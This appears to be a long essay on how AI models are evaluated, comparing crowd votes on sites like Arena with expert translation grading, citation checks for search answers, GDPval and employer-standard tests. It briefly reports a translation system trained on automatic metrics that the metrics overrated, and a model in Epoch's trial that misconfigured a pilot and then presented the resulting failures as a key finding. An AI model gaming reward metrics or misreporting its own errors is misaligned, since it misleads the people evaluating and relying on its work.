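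Machine translations have improved a great deal since 2020, when professionals ranked every human translation above the output of every machine. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgements for 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group, whose members the test could not clearly separate. Human translations were available for 15 pairs and reached the top group in only six.

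For most language pairs, the annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler alternative to MQM. They marked each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then scored the segment from 0 to 100 themselves. Two language pairs used full MQM.

The choice of annotators may again explain part of the result. For six of the 15 pairs, Kocmi and colleagues describe the annotators as professional or paid translators, or as professional linguists. The human translation was in the top group for five of those six. For the other nine pairs, the annotators were either a mixed university group that included students or members of a paid online crowd selected for good work, and the human translation was in the top group for only one. This pattern fits the 2020 results but is far from proof, because the languages also differ, and machines are weaker in some of those that professionals judged,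 such as Icelandic and Estonian. The human translations also varied in quality, and Kocmi and colleagues note that even professional translators make errors.

The same evaluation suggests that when developers train a system on a substitute for human judgement, the substitute can overrate that system. In 2020 nearly all of the automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, agreed with MQM better than WMT's own human raters did. In 2025 a combination of such metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, while people ranked it considerably lower. Its developers had used similar metrics as a reward in training, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest explains the difference.

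The clearest case is English to Egyptian Arabic, where the metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first but people gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 78.5 for the human translation. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian variety. Metrics that don't account for the requested language can easily fail to detect this, and an English speaker who reads no Arabic wouldn't notice it either.

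### How good the experts' marks are

Expert annotation is the best available criterion for judging votes on translation, but it is noisy. In the 2025 evaluation, two annotators' scores for the same segments correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. With a reliability of 0.28, one annotator's scores can be expected to correlate with any other measure at no more than about 0.53, so a vote that disagreed with one expert about one paragraph would be weak evidence that the voter was wrong. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a dependable MQM ranking requires about 950 ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

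Some of the annotations were poor. A researcher who re-examined the English–Serbian data found that annotators had left words that don't exist in Serbian unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. Some had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and then gave it anything from 10 to 90 points.

More skilled annotators find more translation errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors marked, while the assessors marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. Some of the additional errors may be matters of taste, but if most are real, ordinary expert assessment also misses many errors, and translations that it rates as equally good may differ in quality.

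Trained annotators do not agree closely on what counts as an error either. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of MQM on the same texts. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the overlap between the errors two annotators marked was at most 0.51, and agreement on which segments had no errors was 0.10. Agreement was worse for minor errors than for major ones, and this will matter more as systems improve, because minor errors increasingly separate the best systems.

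Marking errors also misses some of what makes a translation good. Literary texts got the highest scores of any type in 2025, but Kocmi and colleagues suspect that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice or the reader's enjoyment, which the annotators had no way to record. During the Serbian re-examination, the annotator began marking "rewards" for passages that departed from the source wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Readers' preferences can help measure these qualities, much as they did with the stories and poems, although someone who reads only the translation can't tell whether it is faithful to the original.

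### Three translations on one screen

WMT has since moved towards comparison while keeping expert judges. Its plan for the 2026 evaluation called contrastive human evaluation one of the year's largest changes (WMT, 2026). Annotators see several translations of the same text together, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100. They can therefore record that all the translations are bad, as Arena users can with the "both are bad" button.

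*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on ten English–Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a professional. Professional translators judged them one, two, three or four at a time. Judging three at a time worked best overall. It cut the average time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

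The gain in quality is less certain than the gain in speed. With three translations on the screen, annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9. They may have stopped flagging trivial errors once they could see the alternatives, or they may have read less closely. Neighbouring translations also slightly affected one another's scores. A translation lost about half a point on average when a stronger one was beside it. This effect is small compared with most of the gaps between systems, and random grouping spreads it evenly.

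The format did affect where the human translation ranked. It came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. It came first in the official 2025 results for the same language pair, but that test included literary texts, which this experiment left out, and used different judges, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show that the order of the best translations depends on the texts, the judges and how the translations are displayed, even when every judge is a professional. Expert judgement is therefore a dependable check on votes about which systems are good, but a less dependable check on votes about which is best.

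WMT adopted the version with three translations for its 2026 evaluation. It also no longer treats a human translation as the default standard. Many of the 2026 language pairs have no purely human reference, and translators were encouraged to correct a machine's draft instead of starting from scratch. According to *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the published judgements, annotators marked 561,481 errors in translations by 48 systems, about half of them major. In the 16 language pairs it examines, only about a fifth of the translated segments were judged more than once. This lets the experts cover more text, which helps in ranking systems, but it leaves most individual translations with a single opinion.

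## Retrieval and answers built on web search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering and include links in their answers. Voters can usually open these links to check an answer, and their votes depend heavily on whether they do, because much of what makes an answer good or bad isn't visible in the answer itself.

### Three ways an answer can fail

Suppose a man asks two models whether he needs a permit to build a shed in his garden. His town changed its rules in January. An answer could fail him in any of these ways:

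- The search finds the wrong documents. The model reports last year's rules, accurately and with a link to them.
- The answer doesn't follow from the documents. The model finds the new rules but cites them for a height limit that they don't contain. The answer then lacks *citation support*, which means that a cited page backs the claim it is attached to.
- The answer leaves out something important. Sheds close to a boundary need the neighbour's consent, and the model never mentions it.

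The man sees two finished answers with links. He can discover the invented height limit by checking the town's page. He will probably notice the missing rule about neighbours if the other answer includes it, but if both omit it, he will see no sign that it is missing. He may not notice that the rules are outdated even if he opens every link, because the old page supports the answer.

### Judging the three separately

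The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has compared search systems for more than thirty years. It now also evaluates written answers built on retrieved documents, and judges three things separately. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each question is two or three sentences long, and the organisers split it into subtopics. For example, a question about how sport affects society has nine subtopics, including athletes' pay and the influence of business.

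Assessors judge the search by grading each retrieved passage from 0 to 4, mainly by how many subtopics it covers. To find out what an answer lacks, the organisers use language models to list facts from the relevant passages. Assessors correct the list, mark some facts as vital, and check which ones each answer contains. Voters don't have this list when they compare two answers. Because it draws on passages that many competing systems found, it can reveal facts missing from both answers, but not facts that all the systems missed.

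For citation support, assessors compare each sentence with the first passage it cites and record full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or none (0). *Precision* is the total points divided by the number of sentences with citations, and *recall* is the total points divided by the number of all sentences. If an answer has one sentence with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. An answer with one fully supported sentence and ten uncited ones would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.09.

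In the part of the evaluation where only people checked the facts, the highest-scoring system fully stated 39% of the vital facts on average. It included at least one listed fact for 70% of the subtopics. The 400-word limit on answers partly explains the omissions, but a reader could easily have thought such an answer was complete.

### What Search Arena's voters preferred

Search Arena, a section of Arena for models with web search, has users compare two answers with a single overall vote. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Users asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of the prompts, and the rest were requests for things like recommendations, analysis or a summary of several sources.

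Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as LMSYS had done for length and layout. If the models are otherwise equal, an answer that is one rescaled unit ahead on a feature with coefficient β has a winning chance of 1/(1 + e^(−β)):

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
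| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning a comparison about as strongly as supporting citations were. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

To label the citations, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of prompt and downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, matched each claim with its link, and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the results.

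This method leaves some doubt about how similar the two effects are. It had no label for partial support, so a page that backed half a claim had to go into one of the other groups. Sorting mistakes would also make the two coefficients look more alike than they should. If the researchers rescaled each feature by its own spread, as is usual, a unit of irrelevant citations may be a different number of links from a unit of supporting ones, so similar coefficients wouldn't mean that each irrelevant link counted as much as each supporting one.

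### Why the coefficients don't show that citations win votes

The coefficient of 0.209 describes an association between citations and winning, which may partly reflect other differences between the answers. Answers with more citations tend to be longer, and Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the effects of length and citations in separate analyses, so some of the association may be due to length. Length also explained much of the apparent effect of lists in LMSYS's data. Answers with more citations may also contain more information. Perplexity's sonar-pro model had an average win rate of 63.9% when it used a larger amount of search material, compared with 57.6% in the standard setting. The larger setting produced more citations, but it also gave the model more information to use.

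Irrelevant citations could also appear in answers that voters prefer for other reasons. If a model adds a sensible inference of its own and links it to a loosely related page, the citation is wrong, but the voter may like the inference. To find out whether the links themselves win votes, researchers would have to show people the same text with and without the links, or with irrelevant links in their place.

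Miroyan and colleagues came close to the first of these tests when they put a search model into Arena's ordinary chat section. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search, and hid the citations. Of 544 votes, 26% favoured the version with search, 29% favoured the version without, and 45% were ties. On factual lookups, however, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). With the citations hidden, voters must have been responding to something in the text, and the researchers noticed that answers with search more often gave precise dates and figures. The result on factual lookups is only suggestive, because the paper's overall p-values match one-sided tests and it tested several kinds of prompt.

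They also tested the version without search in Search Arena, against various models that could search. It won 29% of 315 votes and lost 40%, and the gap was clearest on factual lookups. This fits the idea that people notice missing or outdated facts. But the model also couldn't look up sources to cite, and its opponents were mostly different models, so the result can't isolate the value of searching.

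In another comparison, ten search models answered 500 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. All ten got between 89% and 93% right, but their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 91.2% of the questions right and won 29.3% of its votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right and won 66.7%. Voters clearly responded to something other than accuracy on simple facts. This may have been reasonable, since four fifths of their prompts asked for more than a fact.

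The 68% agreement between experts and users doesn't settle what that something was, since both may have favoured answers with more links.

### Researchers as voters

Citation quality mattered more on *SciArena*, where the voters were researchers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 people with at least two peer-reviewed papers each and trained them for an hour. The recruits asked questions about scientific literature and compared two answers with citations. They tended to prefer answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and to reject answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). When a second expert from a similar field judged the same pairs, the two agreed 82% of the time.

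These voters seem to have distinguished good citations from bad ones, which a researcher who knows the literature can often do without opening a paper. But expertise isn't the only difference between the two sites. SciArena's models had to write plain text without bold type or lists, another language model labelled the citations, and the labels grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together. SciArena also gave both models the same set of up to 30 passages, so its votes can indicate which model used the passages better, but not which would have found better ones.

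*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's votes, also adjusting for how widely an answer spread its citations over different sources, how much content was unique to it, which models were competing and what kind of question it was. The small positive effect of citation count turned negative, and an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The change in the citation count result is a good reason not to read any one coefficient as the effect of adding a citation.

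They also examined 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset whose judges had doctorates or were studying for them. Some answers had numbered citations that didn't match the list of references at the end. When an answer had one standard deviation more of these mismatches, its chance of winning was 10.1 points lower. A reader can see this fault without opening a source, so it makes sense that judges would penalise it. However, every comparison was between the same two models. If one of them made more of these mistakes and was also worse in other ways, the estimate could include the effect of those other faults.

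### Perceived usefulness against citation accuracy

The concern that people like badly sourced answers predates Search Arena. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four early generative search engines on 1,450 questions each in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They hired 34 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each answer was helpful and informative before they checked its citations, so these ratings are close to what a voter who doesn't open links would give.

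| System | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Of the four systems, YouChat seemed the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one in nine of its sentences. Across the four systems, perceived usefulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96.

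That number is very uncertain because it rests on only four points. By the standard formula, its 95% interval runs from almost −1 to slightly above 0. The usefulness ratings also span barely a quarter of a point. The result does show that a system's perceived usefulness is not a safe guide to the quality of its citations, but it doesn't establish that better citations generally make answers seem worse.

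Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose in part because Bing Chat often copied from the pages it cited, which kept its citations accurate even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it copied statements about biological evolution. Raters were right to find answers like this unhelpful. Citation support is only one part of a good answer, and a system can score highly on it by copying irrelevant sentences.

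Later systems don't show a simple trade-off between thoroughness and citation accuracy. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) compared products that write long research reports. Google's system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored highest for comprehensiveness and averaged 111 effective citations per report, but Perplexity's cited more accurately. Among ordinary models with search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall report score and strong citation accuracy.

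Recent models also make fewer such errors, though the rate depends on whether they open the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven configurations of models with search and recorded whether they opened pages or relied on the short snippets in the search results. Answers based only on snippets had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Snippet-only answers were also out of date more often (6.4% against 1.3%). Given the same search results, the share of answers written without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Voters usually can't tell from a link whether the model read the page.

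As with mathematics, errors this rare have little influence on votes. Even if voters caught every unfaithful citation and always voted against the answer containing it, a model with a rate of 2.3% would win only about 52% of the votes against an otherwise equal model with a rate of 6.4%.

### What happens when people check

Checking the citations in two answers takes a lot of work. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of ten models with search, collected about 1.27 million citations from 112,000 answers, or roughly 11 per answer. At that rate, a voter would have 22 or 23 links to open, though some might lead to the same page.

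Checking sources seems to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people did a task with an AI system. Sources made people more confident in their own answers. Those who verified the sources got better at deciding when to rely on the system, though they still relied on it too much at times.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested answers with random citations. People who checked the citations gave these answers an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. But people checked random citations in only 193 cases, and they chose for themselves whether to check, so those who did may have been more suspicious to begin with.

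Even trained judges find citation support hard to assess. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. The humans and GPT-4o chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of the pairs. The humans found no support in 35% of pairs and GPT-4o in 18%. When the researchers examined the disagreements, an independent person judged 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges, although agreement was low with both (a kappa of 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the judges).

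Using a language model to label citations, as Search Arena and SciArena did, may therefore be no worse than using a person, though both kinds of label are noisy.

### Preferences between documents

Researchers who study search engines have used pairwise preferences for decades, with better results. Instead of asking assessors to grade one document at a time for relevance to a query, which is the traditional method, they show two documents and ask which is more relevant. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) reports that Rorvig argued as early as 1990 that preferences measure a document's usefulness better than grades do. He also found that preferences were *transitive*: people who preferred A to B and B to C preferred A to C. Later researchers found that preferences also reflect qualities that a grade for topical relevance can miss, such as how authoritative or recent a document is.

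*Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) cites evidence that assessors are faster and more accurate when they compare documents than when they grade them one by one, and that they notice fine differences they may miss when grading. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) adds that assessors agree with one another more when comparing. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) cites work by Carterette and collaborators as showing gains in speed and accuracy, but notes that Sakai and Zeng collected preferences on more than 100,000 pairs of documents and found no clear advantage over grades.

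Cost is one reason why large evaluations have rarely adopted the method. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs. If preferences are transitive, an assessor can sort the documents with fewer than about 660 comparisons, but that is still far more than a hundred grades. (Search companies can also infer preferences from clicks, for example on a list that interleaves two systems' results.)

These judgements have nearly the same format as an Arena vote, so the format can't be what makes votes on cited answers unreliable. The difference is in the information the judge has. In retrieval research, an assessor typically works from a stated information need and reads the actual documents. *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a test collection for searching Chinese scientific abstracts, shows how thorough this can be, although its assessors graded documents instead of comparing them. They wrote their own topics and had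 an hour of training in judging relevance. They then judged how valuable each abstract would be if they were writing the background section of a paper on the topic.

An assessor who compares two documents can read both in full. A user who compares two answers built on web search has a real need, perhaps a more pressing one than any assessor's, but sees only two models' accounts of documents the user hasn't read.

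### When votes on retrieval are valid

Votes can measure whether citations support an answer's claims if voters read the cited passages. A voting site could make this much easier by displaying the relevant passage beside each claim, so voters don't have to search a long page for it. Hou and colleagues recommend tools like this and clear instructions for judging citations. Voters must also know enough to understand the passage, which is easier when it describes a town's rules on sheds than when it reports a clinical trial.

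To measure the search itself, raters should see the question and compare the documents each system found. A vote on the finished answers measures the search and the writing together, so good writing can hide a poor search. Evaluators can separate the two by changing only one of them. One TREC task and SciArena both give every system the same passages, which isolates the writing. Having one model answer separately from the passages of two search systems would isolate the search.

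Omissions are the hardest flaws to judge by voting. A voter can notice that one answer lacks a vital fact when the other includes it, so her vote carries some information about omissions. To notice a fact missing from both, she needs outside knowledge, either her own or from a list like TREC's. A tax adviser who asks about a rule she uses every week can rely on her own knowledge.

Some requests need little checking. Someone who wants ideas for a weekend in Lisbon can tell which answer she prefers, and it does little harm if an answer leaves out a museum. The man asking about his shed could cast a well-founded vote by finding the town's current rules and comparing both answers with them. But he would then have little need for either answer, so few voters are likely to do this.

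## Which tasks and which judges the votes represent

Arena's overall score combines votes on poems, proofs, translations and many other tasks, in whatever proportions its visitors submit them. The third premise is that these prompts resemble the tasks someone needs a model for, and that the voters resemble the people who will use it. A firm that wants a model to clean up spreadsheets can compare its tasks with the prompts in Arena's published data. It is harder to check whether the voters resemble its staff, because people usually vote without saying who they are.

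### What Arena's visitors ask about

Jung and colleagues found that 30% of the prompts in Arena's 2025 data were about programming and software. They take this as a sign that developers and people who work on AI are over-represented, and note that earlier analyses of Arena and similar collections found the same. To sort the prompts, they had a language model describe each one briefly, then grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters and the clusters into 53 categories, with some corrections by hand. Some visitors were just testing the models. A well-known trick question, how many r's there are in "strawberry", appeared 205 times with minor changes of wording.

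The researchers then ranked the models within each category, by their share of the votes that had a winner, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, so the overall ranking is a good guide to those topics. The correlation was lower for simple queries and quick facts (0.76), web frontend, meaning the visible part of websites (0.70), and data processing and analysis (0.60).

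None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The firm with the spreadsheets would have missed all three if it had drawn up its shortlist from the overall ranking. When the researchers asked a language model to explain these votes, it consistently cited Claude's correctness and precision with structured data. That explanation is plausible, but it is the model's guess at the voters' reasons.

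Noise probably explains part of the low correlation. An average category has about 2,560 prompts, which gives roughly 70 decisive votes per model and a standard error of 6 percentage points on each win rate. The lowest of 53 correlations is also likely to be low partly by chance. But other narrow topics, such as servers and storage, still matched the overall order closely, and three models from one company rose together. So the difference in data processing is probably real, though a new sample of votes might well give a correlation somewhat above 0.60.

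The overall ranking doesn't necessarily suit programmers either, despite their large share of the prompts. Web frontend, a programming topic, has the second-lowest correlation of any topic. Overall scores based on tests can hide the same kind of difference. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

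### Reweighting the votes

Anyone who knows their own mix of tasks can recalculate the result. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against a rival on general chat and 40% on data processing. If data processing makes up a share d of the votes, then

A's share of votes = 0.6(1 − d) + 0.4d = 0.6 − 0.2d

A wins 59% of the votes on a site where data processing is 5% of prompts, which puts it 63 points ahead on Arena's scale. Reweighting the same votes for a user who spends 80% of her time on data processing lowers A's share to 44% and puts it 42 points behind. The two models tie when data processing is half the work.

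Reweighting makes the result less precise because it relies heavily on the few votes that match the user's needs. With 1,000 votes on the two models, 50 of them on data processing, the site's figure of 59% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The user's figure of 44% has a margin of about 11 points, so A might still be the better choice for her. Her estimate is about as precise as one from 80 votes collected in proportion to her tasks.

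Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this kind of recalculation. Users choose categories, set a weight for each and see how the ranking changes. They can also read sample prompts to check that a category contains what its name implies. The researchers tried it with only ten practitioners, so the trial can show how people might use such a tool but not whether it leads them to better models.

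A company can take the weights from its own records. For a product for the general public, data on how people use existing chatbots could help. One source is Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer, which draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages (introduced in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The method assumes that Arena's data-processing prompts resemble the user's own. Jung and colleagues found that prompts requiring real precision with structured data were rare among many lighter requests. A firm whose spreadsheets have 40,000 rows of customer records can't learn much from votes on ten-row tables, and few people would paste such records into a public website. Weighting also can't correct votes from people who overlooked errors in data processing, and giving those votes more weight increases the effect of their oversights.

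### A French voting site

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site run by the French government. It uses the same kind of blind vote as Arena but draws a different public. The site opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its data are in French, whereas most of Arena's early conversations were in English.

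The topics differ as well. Natural science and technology make up 18% of the topic labels and education another 14%, probably because schools and universities use the site heavily. A prompt can have more than one label, so these figures aren't shares of prompts. In a separate analysis of more than 175,000 of the site's conversations, the startup Bunka.ai found that people mainly wanted to learn something, get advice, create content or look up information. Health prompts were mostly requests for advice, and science prompts were mostly about learning.

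The site has published a Bradley–Terry ranking since November 2025. Termignon and colleagues call it indicative rather than definitive, because it depends on who chooses to visit and what they ask. Even a large difference between the French ranking and Arena's would be hard to interpret, since the two sites differ in language, topics, voters and available models. To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers would have to show the same answers to different groups, as in the experiments with trained writers and professional translators.

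The French site can't easily compare its voters by age or region either. It doesn't require an account, so people can start at once, but the organisers know little about them. This could matter soon, because a national digital-skills programme is expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. In a hypothetical example, students prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If students cast 20% of the votes, A gets 48% and loses. If they cast 60%, A gets 54% and wins, although neither model has changed. The organisers could not rule out such a shift without knowing which voters were students.

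On political questions, voters' values may decide the result. Jung and colleagues used three language models to find 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes in Arena's data and to label each answer as balanced or as taking a side. About 6% of the answers took a side. Voters picked a winner between a one-sided answer and a balanced one 81 times, and chose the one-sided answer in 54% of those votes. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 65%, so there is no clear preference.

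An even split like this can arise because voters don't care whether an answer takes a side, or because those who share its view vote for it and those who disagree vote against it. In the second case, a different political mix of voters would produce a different winner. Telling the two cases apart requires information about the voters.

### Professionals who compare finished work

OpenAI changed both the tasks and the judges in a test of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly computer-based work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

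For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's. They saw the request and any reference files, but not who had produced each piece, and they ranked the pieces and explained their choices. A comparison took more than an hour on average, whereas the graduate students who re-judged Arena battles took three to five minutes. Each model completed every task three times, and three people judged each result, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work, though graders could save some time by ranking several pieces at once.

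Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original test, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. It was especially good at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate, which here included following instructions and calculating correctly. So even professionals who had an hour to judge did not put the most accurate model first. Their choice may have been reasonable, because a client also has to read and use the slides. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Telling it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

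The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, the two-rater model predicts this rate if each grader picks the better piece 82% of the time, barely more than the 80% implied by the agreement between experts and users on Search Arena. The small difference doesn't show that an hour of expert grading achieves little, because people have more to disagree about in seven hours' work than in a chat reply, and closely matched pieces lower agreement however good the judges are.

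Other graders reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated how bad its work was. Most often they called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Catastrophic work, about 3% of all ratings, was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. These ratings show how badly a model fails when it loses, which a win rate doesn't measure. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, at most about 2% of all its work was catastrophic.

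### From a win rate to hours saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what their win rates would mean for a professional's time. In one scenario, an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the model's work isn't good enough. If w is the model's win rate, then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task alone

On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The model's own time was a matter of minutes. Dividing 404 by the expected time gives the speed-up:

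| Model | Win rate against the expert | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

A model has to win about 27% of the time (109/404) before it saves any time. GPT-4o wins less often than that, so an expert who used it this way would take longer than she would working alone. Scores that only compare models with each other can't reveal this threshold, so a model could be far ahead of its rivals on Arena and still be below it.

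These results are calculated rather than measured from people at work, and some of the assumptions make them too low while others make them too high. The formula treats every piece that loses to the expert's as worthless, although graders called much of GPT-5's losing work acceptable. It also assumes that reviewers catch every piece that isn't good enough. The researchers note that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which in some jobs could outweigh many hours saved.

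### Parity on one test and 6% on another

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that a later model, GPT-5.2, matched industry experts on GDPval, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. It also says that AI's economic effects remained muted, and argues that GDPval doesn't fully reflect real work.

Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a second test that compares them with professionals. Human evaluators compare a model's work on a whole freelance project with the version a paid professional delivered. In the latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. GPT-5.5 scored this low even though it is newer than GPT-5.2, which had drawn level with experts on GDPval.

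In both tests, people compare a model's work with a professional's, so the format can't explain much of this gap. The projects differ from GDPval's tasks, and the evaluators may also have applied a stricter standard. Either way, careful human judgement of realistic work doesn't guarantee a representative result. The GDPval score would have badly misled someone who wanted to know whether a model can take over freelance projects.

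Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. The requests contain all the background a model needs, whereas workers often have to find out what their manager wants. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. The blinding was also imperfect, because graders might have recognised a model by its style and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

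GDPval's overall result also depends on its mix of tasks. Each of the 44 occupations supplies five of the 220 graded tasks, regardless of how many people do that job. The strongest models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade but did worse in other sectors. An employer could reweight the results as the spreadsheet user did, but five tasks are very little evidence about any one occupation.

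### Grading against an employer's standard

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work. Epoch AI did so in October 2026, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) outline the design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks, without human help. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment planning. The models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account.

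In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked each piece against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work, rather than picking the better of two pieces. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong and colleagues stress that 65% still means failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader quickly comparing two finished reports could miss this mistake and might even have found this report the more interesting one. To see the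 error, she would have to ask why the runs had failed and look at the settings.

In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's benchmark index.

The index is based on benchmarks, not votes, so this result doesn't test Arena's ranking directly. It does show that models can lead a broad measure and still fall short of what one organisation requires. A set of 11 tasks, like October's, is too small to separate similar models. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The October tie at 65% is then consistent with a true gap of up to about 15 points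 in either direction. The results also reflect Epoch's own preferences. Its designers like clean, simple charts, and they faulted Fable 5.1 for a cluttered one that another employer might have accepted.

### Expertise, time and written criteria

Careful grading of this kind differs from an Arena vote in that the judge knows the subject, spends much longer and may work from written criteria. None of these evaluations tests these differences separately, but each difference plausibly helps with a different kind of error.

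Experts can recognise faults that a layperson would miss even after looking. The best evidence comes from translation, where professionals and crowdworkers used the same scale with the same source text and still ranked a human translation very differently. Other faults take time rather than expertise to find, but few people look for them, and an expert in a hurry may miss them too. For example, Arena's voters could have caught the wrong taxes and discounts with a calculator.

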